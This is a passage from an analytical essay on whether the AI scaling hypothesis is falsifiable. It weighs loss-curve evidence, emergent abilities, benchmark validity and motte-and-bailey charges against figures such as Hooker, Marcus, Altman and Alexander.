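Many researchers share these doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, 67 per cent of them academics and 19 per cent from companies (AAAI, 2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield artificial general intelligence.

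The survey question covered "current AI approaches," which includes every method now in use, but The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported the result as being about language models alone. The question also set no compute budget or date, so respondents were giving opinions on the version of the hypothesis that no observation can refute.

The survey measures opinion and does not test the scaling hypothesis. Informed opinion about scaling has also been wrong before, as in 2020, when researchers argued in print against building larger models shortly before GPT-3. But because three quarters of these respondents expect the general-AI version to fail, that version is a risky prediction in Popper's sense. If an advocate predicted success within a stated budget and was right, the prediction would have passed a severe test.

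### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere and now runs Adaption Labs, presents the most data for this view. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) compares models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which developers submit models for testing. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored well below Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. Over two years, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion.

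She attributes the change partly to better data. Developers remove duplicates and discard poor text, so a model learns more from each token. Better training methods, such as instruction finetuning (extra training on examples of following instructions), also help.

Her chart is biased because it compares the best small model with every large one and leaves out the large models that won. The number of large models that lose can grow simply because developers submit more of them. Parameter count is also a poor measure of compute, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as a 176-billion-parameter one uses the same training compute. Still, the leaderboard is enough to refute the crude claim that size decides which model is better.

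A small new model that beats a larger old one does not refute the loss version, which concerns what happens when a developer adds compute and keeps the data and the method the same. Suppose that a new recipe gets as much out of each operation as the old one got out of 20. It would multiply *effective compute*, the compute adjusted for better algorithms, by 20. A new model trained with a tenth of an old model's compute would then have twice its effective compute, and on Branwen's curve its loss would be about 3 per cent lower. Both recipes would still follow a power law with the same exponent, with the new line below the old one. To refute the loss version with small models, a critic would have to train several sizes with one recipe and find that the larger ones did no better.

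But if better recipes can outweigh a tenfold difference in compute, the loss version may be true and still be a poor guide to where a laboratory should spend its next billion dollars, which is the question Hooker is interested in.

Hooker widened the argument in a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises its main point as being that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss on held-out text, and that results for tasks people care about are "murky or inconsistent". Hooker therefore accepts the loss version but disputes the capability version. She also uses the emergence version against its advocates. If abilities appear out of nowhere, she says in a passage quoted in Mozilla Ventures' *Everything Intelligent Adapts*, scaling laws "don't actually equip us to know what is coming".

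She went further in interviews in 2026, telling The Indian Express in *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* that "scaling laws are broken now". In Hindustan Times' *Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models*, she called the transformer "saturated", arguing that companies no longer get triple or quadruple gains from more compute. The power law never predicted such gains in loss, since even a thousandfold increase in compute lowers loss by only 28 per cent on Branwen's curve. If she means gains in usefulness, which is a different quantity, she would need to name the tasks.

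In February 2026, Hooker told Observer that no leading laboratory would quadruple the size of its model in the next year (*Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.'s Conventional Wisdom*, 2026). Outsiders will struggle to check this while companies keep model sizes secret. The prediction could also come true for reasons unrelated to failing returns. For example, Epoch AI expects compute to grow more slowly because investors are cautious and larger projects take longer to finish (*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*).

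### Rising scores and smaller training runs

If AI progress had stalled, test scores should have levelled off. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. A September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4, released in March 2023. The index shows no plateau, which is strong evidence that progress has not stalled.

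Critics can reply that the index tracks scores over time but does not show what caused the gains. GPT-5 set a new high on it, yet Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5. Scores can therefore rise without bigger pretraining runs. This comparison has the same limit as Hooker's, since the two models differ in method as well as compute. It also does not show whether a larger GPT-5 would have been better.

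Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and better techniques statistically, using 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and controlling for release date and developer. Among the most capable models, training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Among less capable models, better techniques greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level, and some companies were consistently better at making small models. These results are consistent with Hooker's leaderboard but don't support her claim that the largest models have stopped gaining from compute, at least up to 2025.

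Even a careful regression may not separate the gains due to scale from those due to new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and are useful only in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design that uses only part of the network for each token is equivalent to 1.1 times as much compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as much in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A critic could reasonably credit that fourfold gain to the method, and an advocate could reasonably credit it to scale. To separate the two effects, a laboratory would have to train models with the old and new methods at both sizes and publish all four results.

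## The view that the strong version cannot be refuted

Marcus and Hooker think the evidence against scaling already exists. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no evidence could refute the most ambitious scaling claim, because its advocates never make a prediction that could fail. Their paper is a short conference manuscript from 2024. It seems to have no journal version or published reply, but later work discusses many of the same issues.

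### From falling loss to unpredictable abilities

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that the loss version is falsifiable, since a larger model's loss could fail to fit the power law. But they call this version "empirically uninteresting" on its own. Researchers care about loss mainly because they think a model with lower loss can do more.

They call the link the *compression hypothesis*, which is closely related to Branwen's pretraining thesis. To predict text it has never seen, a model must replace memorised patterns with denser statistical summaries, and many researchers believe that the best summaries simulate whatever produced the text. Sutskever said in a 2023 interview that good prediction "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind a token. The Othello experiments give this some support. But the mathematical case for it concerns how simple the trained model is, and researchers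 usually judge simplicity by counting parameters, which can be very misleading. For example, the function sin(ωx) has only one parameter, ω, but at any number of well-chosen points, some value of ω will produce any given pattern of positive and negative values. Few researchers have measured how a network's complexity changes during training.

The next step is from compression to emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find this too broad because nearly every human ability would qualify, including language, which children acquire over several years. They add two criteria from Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford. The ability must appear *sharply*, going from almost undetectable to near its maximum, and *unpredictably*, so that it is hard to predict at what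 scale the jump will come.

Once unpredictability is part of the hypothesis, an advocate can't name an ability or a scale in advance. The advocate can only say that larger models may do something new, a statement with the same existential form as "there are white ravens".

Cognitive scientists also talk about emergence without running into this problem. Some argue that decision making and rule use emerge from many simple processing units, while their opponents attribute these abilities to symbol manipulation. Both sides are trying to explain abilities that people plainly have, so evidence can count against either.

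### What a test score measures

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's second objection is that even if an advocate names an ability, nobody knows how to test for it in a machine. A test has *ecological validity* if it reflects how its subject behaves in the circumstances where the ability is useful. Great apes cooperate and compete with one another, so we have reason to expect them to track what others know and want. Different tests of this skill give correlated results, which is evidence that they measure the same underlying ability. Language models have no comparable evolutionary history or childhood.

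Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the IQ test as an example. Commentators gave GPT-4 an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. The test is thought to measure general intelligence because of correlations found in human scores, and the models' results lacked those correlations. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore consider the models' IQ figures meaningless. They do not conclude that the models lack intelligence, because a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers.

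This objection limits what an advocate can infer from a good score, but a prediction about the score can still be refuted. If someone forecasts 80 per cent on a fixed exam and the model gets 50, the forecast has failed whatever the exam measures. The objection also matters less for useful work. A program that runs correctly is a success in its own right, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves say that cognitive ability comes down to "reliable success in action".

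Researchers can check a test without an evolutionary story. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical analysis by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, gives two conditions under which a benchmark score is evidence of a wider ability. The model must not have trained on the test, and it must have learned the intended concept. Image classifiers failed the second condition when they recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Researchers could discover this by changing the background.

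### The proposed remedies

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers score each ability in several ways, including measures that give partial credit, because an all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look like a jump. They also recommend *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, design and analysis before they run an experiment, so that they can't choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. They also ask for a theory that predicts which abilities models will have at which scales and explains why.

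Nguyen's account of the field suggests why preregistration is rare. He describes most deep-learning research as exploratory. Researchers start from a system that works, change something and report what improves, so successful results seldom confirm a prediction. He treats scaling laws as one of the few exceptions. But he is less insistent on having a theory first. He thinks that if researchers agreed on a measurable definition of general AI, developers might make progress towards it without understanding why their methods work.

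The theory that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for would have to solve several open problems. The research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists among its open questions how to define an emergent capability formally, how far a scaling law for a particular task must extrapolate to be useful, and how to predict the scale at which a trend will change shape.

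### Unpredictable by definition or by observation

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's case depends on advocates actually claiming unpredictability. The 2022 definition comes closest, stating that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating the performance improvements on smaller-scale models". The evidence is a set of past results. On one test of three-digit addition, models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters got 1, 8 and 80 per cent right. It would be hard to guess the third score from the first two. But the definition rules out only one way of forecasting, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* leaves open whether more scaling will bring further emergent abilities.

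Other advocates describe scaling as more predictable. In *A new AI scaling law shell game*, Marcus quotes Sam Altman as saying that deep learning "gets better with scale… predictably". Branwen's strong hypothesis doesn't include unpredictability either. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin have therefore made a common remark about past models part of the hypothesis.

If unpredictability is part of the definition of an emergent ability, then an ability that someone forecasts correctly was never emergent, so preregistration could not confirm the strong hypothesis even in principle. If unpredictability is instead a general claim about how abilities appear, one good forecast of a sharp jump would count against it. Few advocates would mind, since they could still claim that scale brings new abilities and could also predict when they will appear.

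Some of the apparent unpredictability may come from sparse data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) plotted many more models on four tasks that the 2022 paper had labelled emergent and found smooth S-shaped curves. This is evidence against the sharpness criterion, but weaker evidence against unpredictability, because fitting a smooth curve to finished models is easier than forecasting where the next curve will start to rise. Schaeffer, who argues that scoring methods create many of the jumps, still says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that bigger models perform better, so one can reject emergence and still accept the capability version.

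Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, drop both Stanford criteria as requirements. They argue that in the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it allows a new and shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can describe a fluid by its mass, length, pressure and time without tracking its molecules, and this requires no sudden change. Like Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, they think researchers use "emergence" too loosely. But they would look for evidence inside the network, because a benchmark score alone cannot show that a model has reorganised what it has learned.

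Krakauer and colleagues cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image networks. As a network grows, its error on new data can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of the learned weights changed qualitatively at the peak. A hypothesis that predicts such a change at a stated size would be refuted if the change did not happen there. Krakauer and colleagues still regard emergent intelligence in language models as unproven.

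### Naming the ability in advance

An advocate who drops the claim that new abilities appear unpredictably can name an ability, a test for it and a limit on the compute needed to reach it. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming results came close to this, though it extrapolated a skill that smaller models already showed.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a bolder attempt. The researchers predicted that "advice restraint", apparently a readiness to hold back advice, would emerge at the middle tier of commercial model families. The prediction failed at all four transitions they had named. The restraint score did not cross their threshold for emergence in any of the four families, and in Qwen3.5, a family of open models, it barely changed with size.

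The failure is weaker evidence about scale than it seems. A flat score may mean that the test is broken, or that even the smallest model already passes it. In the second case, the ability appeared at a smaller scale than predicted, so a good preregistration should specify how to interpret a pass at the smallest size. In another case, the researchers predicted gradual change but found an abrupt one. They took this as evidence against their model of scaling and did not adjust the measure to rescue it, which is the discipline that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want. However, the predictions concerned product tiers, which can differ in training as well as compute.

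Forecasts like these are risky in Popper's sense. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho, reanalysed existing data on how task performance grows with scale and found a predictable pattern only 39 per cent of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely alter the pattern. An advocate who names a task therefore has to specify the setting too, or a critic can't tell a failed forecast from an unlucky choice of test conditions.

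### Where the exponent range comes from

The loss version has its own problem, which lies in the two ranges that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give for its exponent (0.07 to 0.35 and 0.1 to 0.35). They take the wider range from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a study by Baidu's research laboratory that measured how error falls as the *training set* grows. The team searched for the best-fitting model at each training set size. The last column below is calculated from the exponents.

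| Task | Exponent for training-set size | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Classifying images, one guess | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Classifying images, five guesses | 0.488 | about 4 times |

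The two language-modelling exponents are below 0.1, so the narrower range didn't cover language models even in the study it came from. The exponent also changes with the scoring method, since the same image models gave 0.309 or 0.488 depending on how many guesses they were allowed.

Compute grows faster than data because the best model also gets bigger. Hestness and colleagues found that the size of the best word model grew roughly as the 0.69 power of the amount of text. If compute is proportional to model size times text, it grew as the 1.69 power, so the data exponent of 0.066 becomes a compute exponent of 0.066 / 1.69, or about 0.04. The same calculation for the character models gives about 0.05. These rough conversions agree well with the exponents Kaplan and colleagues found, which were 0.050 when they adjusted for the most efficient batch size (the amount of text processed before each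 update) and 0.057 when they did not. The language-model exponent is therefore consistent with the older study, and the mismatch arises because Rushing and Gomez-Lavin applied a range for data to compute.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite Kaplan and colleagues' law as support, so they can't have meant the range as a strict condition. That leaves only a claim about shape, which a plateau in loss would refute.

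A plateau is harder to see when the exponent is small. Doubling compute lowers loss by about 22 per cent if the exponent is 0.35 but by only 3.4 per cent if it is 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing a network's shape while keeping its size fixed can shift loss by a few per cent, as much as doubling compute does at the smaller exponent. A tenfold increase in compute gives a clearer signal, lowering loss by about 11 per cent at that exponent. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right that the loss version is falsifiable, but it is "easily" falsifiable only for small models, where a tenfold increase costs little.

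### Excuses for a bad loss curve

Researchers can also defend the loss version by blaming the training for results that don't fit. Hestness and colleagues divide a typical learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has too little data to do better than guessing. In the second, the error follows a power law, and in the third it levels off at a floor. A point off the line in the first or third region therefore doesn't count against the law.

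Points in the middle can be explained away too. When the word models drifted above the line at 10 per cent of the dataset, and the character models at 2 per cent, the team responded by searching harder for good *hyperparameters*, the settings that researchers choose before training. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. The tuned word models ended on the line or just above it, and the team inferred that more searching would probably bring the remaining ones down to it.

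The excuse had support, because better settings did lower the loss. But the inference assumed the law that the experiment was supposed to test. The tuning was also one-sided, since the team tuned harder when a model did worse than the line predicted. In a stricter test, the team would set the same tuning effort for every model size in advance and accept the result.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated the scale at which their own laws should fail. Their rule for dividing compute between model size and training text made the text grow slowly as compute increased. At a large enough scale, their law for compute would therefore predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7 nats per token, and warned that the numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They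 expected the trend to level off at or before that point.

This forecast clearly ruled out a loss curve with no bend at a scale that mattered, because 10,000 petaflop/s-days is less than three times GPT-3's compute. However, the calculation depended on the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues overturned, so a laboratory that trains past the crossing on much more text and sees no bend has not met the forecast's conditions. Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that 1.7 nats might be close to the unpredictability of language itself. A model with a clearly lower loss on the same kind of text would still refute that conjecture.

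A more flexible formula makes it easier to explain away a failed prediction. *Broken* neural scaling laws join several power-law stretches into one curve, with a break wherever the slope changes. A commenter on *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, an interview about the method, complained that it gives "no predictive ability to determine when the next break will occur". Someone replied that it can predict the next break if the relevant parameter is large enough, meaning that the bend is gradual, but only with a very large number of repeated runs. It cannot predict a sharp break. Unless researchers limit the number of breaks before the large run, such a formula can fit almost any curve afterwards.

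Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's division between a testable and an untestable hypothesis is therefore less sharp than they suggest. Researchers have often set the conditions of a test in advance when predicting loss, because they have a formula to fit, but have seldom done so when predicting new abilities.

### Whether the loss version is uninteresting

Later writers disagree that the loss version matters little by itself. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls test loss the most important measurement of any machine-learning system. It compares scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists found in data and explained only later. Researchers have not yet agreed on why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Hestness and colleagues noted that earlier theory predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, far from what they measured. A theory that derived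 the observed exponents could make much more specific predictions than that loss will keep falling.

Nguyen says the curve matters in practice because developers can use it to estimate a large model's final loss before paying to train it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also mention this use, so by "uninteresting" they can only mean that the curve alone is not enough to establish what a model can do.

Pessimists have also used the loss version. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues that the scaling laws severely limit how far language models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions. This argument depends on the laws continuing to hold, whereas Marcus warned in 2022 that they might not. A new method that made loss fall much faster with compute would undercut Coveney and Succi's argument, even though it would break the published curve.

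## Whether advocates assert one claim and defend another

The loss version has survived tests, but the general-AI version cannot fail one until somebody specifies a budget for it. An advocate could exploit this difference by promoting general AI and then defending only the loss curves when someone objects. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), named this manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle.

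The castle's *motte* was a mound with a stone tower on it, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The *bailey* was the pleasant land around the mound, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. People lived in the bailey, withdrew to the motte when attackers pressed them hard, and returned when the attackers gave up. One of Shackel's examples is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth "is already power" but also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Foucault's remarks are radical if the word has its ordinary meaning, but under his definition they are unremarkable comments about institutions.

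For scaling, the motte (the claim defended) would be that loss falls predictably, and the bailey (the claim asserted) would be that scale brings general AI. The comparison is imperfect because Shackel describes mottes as dull truths and baileys as falsehoods. The loss claim led to predictions that informed people expected to fail, and nobody has shown that the general-AI claim is false. Proving that an advocate had switched between the two claims would therefore show only that the advocate had argued badly.

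In a 2014 post on an Oxford ethics blog, Shackel named "Motte, therefore Bailey" as the crudest fallacy that such a doctrine allows. An advocate of scaling would commit it by arguing that general AI is coming because the loss curves have held, and could do so without ever retreating from a claim.

### What "scaling" refers to

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objected to this inference in *AI scaling myths* (2024). Like Hooker, they pointed out that the laws cover only loss. The laws don't predict which abilities will appear or whether new ones will keep appearing. Narayanan and Kapoor also accused chief executives who had predicted general AI within three years of saving face by "watering down what they mean by AGI". Redefining AGI in this way would be Foucault's move with a different word. The accusation is serious, but they name no executive.

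Marcus made a related charge in his "shell game" essay of November 2024, after Satya Nadella told a Microsoft conference on 19 November that "we are seeing the emergence of a new scaling law" for inference compute. Marcus argued that advocates had replaced a precise claim with a vague one. They had once claimed to know "pretty much exactly how well a given LLM will do", he wrote, but by late 2024 they were offering only "I think it will get better, not sure how much". The precise claim had justified very expensive bets, because an investor could know what a given sum would buy.

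Marcus exaggerates what Kaplan and colleagues' formula could do, since it predicted loss, not how well a model would do a job. But he is right that Nadella announced a law without a formula. A testable law for inference compute would specify a set of problems and a curve. For example, it might predict that a model which solves 50 per cent of the problems with 1,000 tokens of reasoning will solve 60 per cent with 10,000 and 70 per cent with 100,000. It would also have to specify which kinds of problem it covers, since Marcus noted that o1, the OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, was no better than GPT-4 in some cases.

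Beren Millidge, who trains language models and supports scaling, has since conceded much of this. He wrote in August 2026 that the target of scaling "has shifted amorphously" since GPT-3. At different times it has meant more parameters, more compute, more or better data, more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), and more inference compute. Millidge finds clear laws only for pretraining, where they relate a model's size and the amount of text from a fixed source to its loss on that kind of text. He knows of no widely accepted public law for reinforcement learning. He also says that people apply the idea of proven scaling laws "much more broadly than is technically warranted", and that nobody now pretrains on web text the way Hoffmann and colleagues did.

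Millidge doesn't conclude that the broader idea is wrong. He finds it hard to see how more compute, data or parameters could fail to help "if designed well". That condition is another auxiliary assumption, and a broad one. Millidge lists ten ways for a run to go wrong, from unsuitable data to subtle software faults that appear only at large scale, and says that most attempts at scaling fail. The list is useful to engineers, but an advocate could also use any item on it to explain away a failed run.

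Changing the target isn't dishonest in itself, since a laboratory that gets less from bigger pretraining runs has good reason to try reinforcement learning instead. It becomes a problem when a speaker cites the record of the loss laws as evidence for a method that has no comparable record.

### What would prove the charge

A fair test requires one speaker who claims that scale will bring general AI but, when challenged, defends only the modest claim as if he had never said more. The evidence would be stronger if he returned to the bold claim once the criticism died down, since Shackel describes the pattern as "systematic vacillation". Someone who honestly revises a view admits he was wrong or cites new evidence, and doesn't quietly return to the old position.

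An advocate may reply that different people made the two claims. Shackel accepts this as a defence against the charge of fallacy, because a fallacy needs a single argument, but he doesn't accept it for a doctrine. If several people say they believe the same doctrine, some of them can advance its bold part while relying on others to defend the safe part.

But a critic then has to show that the people in question share a doctrine, and Yann LeCun's case shows how that can go wrong. On 7 May 2022 he joined in mocking Marcus's "wall" essay. Ten days later he posted a thread on the obstacles to human-level AI. Marcus's *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* quoted it with approval because LeCun agreed that scale alone was unlikely to be enough. "We have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how," LeCun said, according to The Decoder's *Scaling Uber Alles*. Yet Marcus's *Has Sam Altman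 gone full Gary Marcus?* (2023) described him as one of the first technology leaders to "switch from cheerleader to skeptic". The dates suggest that LeCun simultaneously rejected the claim that deep learning had hit a wall and the claim that scale would be enough.

### Four advocates on the record

LeCun's thread was part of an argument that Nando de Freitas, a research leader at DeepMind, had started on 14 May 2022. After DeepMind announced Gato, he wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He said that solving the challenges of scaling would deliver general AI. This is a bold claim, but in the full thread, which The Next Web reproduced, he used "scale" very broadly, to include smarter memory, innovative data and faster, more efficient models. He also said that research was still needed, for example on S4, a network design that can handle long sequences. Marcus admitted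 at the time that his own label for the view, "Scaling-Uber-Alles", was not entirely fair. On whether de Freitas retreated under criticism, Marcus wrote later that year that he had pointed out many problems and de Freitas had never replied.

Nadella, by contrast, was under challenge but had no bold claim to retreat from. New Savanna's *Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?* quotes him acknowledging the debate about whether the scaling laws had hit a wall. He turned from training to inference, but he openly called the inference law new, and Marcus's essay cites no earlier promise from him that bigger training runs would produce general AI.

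There is even less evidence about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), he said that general AI "could come as early as 2026". This forecast doesn't mention scale, and it gives only the earliest possible date, so an arrival in 2030 wouldn't refute it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has the longest record. He mocked Marcus's essay in April 2022, but the essay made several claims and it is unclear which he was rejecting. On 1 November 2023, someone at Cambridge asked him whether further scaling of language models would lead to general AI. "I think we need another breakthrough," he answered, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. He allowed that it might all emerge if developers pushed scale "super far", but not "within reason". Partway through, he switched from general intelligence to superintelligence and made discovering new physics the test for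 it, which is a much harder test.

He sounded more confident a year later. In a 2024 essay quoted in Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* (Marcus, 2025) quotes him as saying in November 2024 that "There is no wall". By January 2025 he was claiming that OpenAI knew how to build general AI as people usually understand it.

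Sam Altman's *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, contains the clearest example of asserting one claim and defending another. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", meaning mainly training compute, data and inference compute, and that the scaling laws predicting this were accurate over many orders of magnitude. The published laws that have been accurate over such a range predict loss, but he cited them as evidence about intelligence and extended them to inference. His formula implies that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, which nobody can check because he gave no unit or test for intelligence.

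Marcus called Altman's bet on a new architecture, in March 2026, "a significant retrenchment" from the claim of January 2025, but the bet is compatible with that claim. When asked directly in 2023, Altman said that scaling language models would probably not be enough, rather than that he had only ever meant loss curves. His later confidence may also have been honest, because OpenAI released o1 in between and he may have seen it as the breakthrough he had asked for. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, Marcus accuses him of "retrenching like mad" after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, but an honest forecaster would also become more cautious after a disappointment. The evidence shows that Altman moved from claims about loss to claims about intelligence without support, but not that he retreated to the claims about loss when challenged.

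### The same charge against the critics

Advocates say that their critics also change position. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen parodies sceptics who now find it "boringly obvious" that larger models get better results, as if nobody had ever doubted it. The passage describes a general attitude and doesn't identify anyone who first doubted the claim and later called it obvious, so it is no stronger evidence than the same charge against scaling advocates.

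In June 2022, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a more specific complaint, about Marcus. Alexander had done much to popularise Shackel's concept, as he recalls in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). He described a cycle in which a company shows off a new model, Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails and says they need true intelligence, a larger model passes them, and the critics move on to slightly harder tasks. Alexander had also bet a reader that image generators would improve in the same way. He retested six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and the newer version got four of them clearly right.

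Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that the model no longer failed on some of the examples. It now answered correctly that clothes left at the dry cleaner's were still there, though it still advised a lawyer with stained trousers to wear a bathing suit to court. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because the "underlying problem", a lack of cognitive models of the world, remained. He denied moving the goalposts, saying that he and Ernest Davis had set them out in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI* before they had heard of GPT-2.

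Davis also noted that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old version had failed, so he could not notice answers that had become worse. If two versions each answered at random and were right half the time, the second would still appear to fix about half of the first one's mistakes. On the full set of questions that he and Marcus had used, Davis found a much smaller improvement and some answers that had got worse.

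Marcus kept his general claim after the failures he cited were repaired. This is not a motte-and-bailey retreat, which goes from a bold claim to a modest one, because "language models lack a model of the world" is bolder than "GPT-3 gets this prompt wrong". He had also published the general claim before Alexander challenged him. His mistake is closer to "Motte, therefore Bailey". If each failure was evidence that something basic was missing, each repair should be at least slight evidence against that idea, but Marcus didn't say how many repairs would change his mind.

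Marcus has also narrowed his description of his target. His 2022 essay was titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In February 2025 he said he had been warning for nearly three years about "the pure scaling of LLMs", meaning more data and more parameters. Progress through reinforcement learning or longer reasoning counts against the claim about deep learning but not the one about pure scaling.

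### Whether the underlying problem is separate from its symptoms

Alexander pressed the point in a second essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He supposed that GPT-2 solved 20 per cent of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 solved 40 per cent, and asked why a later model should not reach 100, since Marcus could not name a kind of problem that such models would never solve. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right against GPT-3's 63, and noted that the child was not missing any part of the brain that adults have. Alexander suspected that modelling the world is a deeper level of pattern-matching, which a network could acquire gradually as it grew, though he was close to 50-50 on this.

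If Alexander is right, the underlying problem is only the sum of the mistakes and will shrink as they do, but if Marcus is right, a model could stop making the known mistakes and still fail on new ones. Alexander's argument also has a weakness, because he says the model that reaches 100 per cent might be GPT-5 or GPT-10 "or whatever", which sets no limit on how much scaling it could take. He did date a related claim, giving a 66 per cent chance that by 2030 a model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning.

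In his second reply, Marcus complained that Alexander had accused him of claiming proof when he had only claimed evidence. Marcus quoted the word "prove" from the essay, but the sentence now reads "provide evidence", so Alexander seems to have accepted the correction. Marcus then said he would post a video admitting that he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was "just bigger" than GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

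The "underlying" claim therefore does rule something out, but the words "just bigger" make the condition hard to meet. Developers rarely enlarge a model and change nothing else, so Marcus could credit a success to the other changes. He had already noticed that advocates of scaling could use the same loophole. When Alexander gave a 90 per cent chance that the first general AI would be a "descendant" of the deep learning behind GPT-3, Marcus objected that advocates might claim victory even for a system that was half language model and half symbolic program. He proposed counting it as a paradigm shift if developers made a language model one component of a larger system with a memory for symbolic statements. But De Freitas could call the same system a success for scale, because he listed smarter memory among the challenges of scaling and thought that big networks could handle symbols without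 difficulty.

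## When "not enough scale yet" is a fair defence

When a model fails at something, an advocate of scaling can reply that the model was too small. Scott Alexander relied on this reply in his argument with Marcus, saying that the model that could solve every reasoning problem might be GPT-5 or GPT-10. The reply is sometimes correct, and researchers who never accepted it would have given up on methods that later worked.

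### Small-scale failures that larger models repaired

GPT-2 could attempt a task from a description or a few examples, without further training, but it did poorly. Brown and colleagues report that it scored 4 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. On CoQA, which tests conversation about a passage of text, it scored 55, more than 35 points behind the best system. A reasonable reader could have concluded that the method didn't work.

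Brown and colleagues noted that the largest language models had grown from 100 million to 17 billion parameters within a few years. Each increase had brought improvements, and loss had fallen smoothly. They thought it plausible that learning from examples would improve in the same way, and tested this with GPT-3, a model ten times larger than the biggest of these. It scored 85 on CoQA.

Reasoning models are a later case. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), earlier systems already used extra inference compute, but reinforcement learning made this far more effective once models were large enough for such training to work. Size might matter because reinforcement learning needs successes to reward, as the believer argues in Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. If a model writes a correct long proof once in 100 attempts,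 the developer can reward that attempt and the success rate will rise, but at one success in a billion attempts there is almost never anything to reward. A test of the method on a small model would then fail, and the failure would be weak evidence about larger models.

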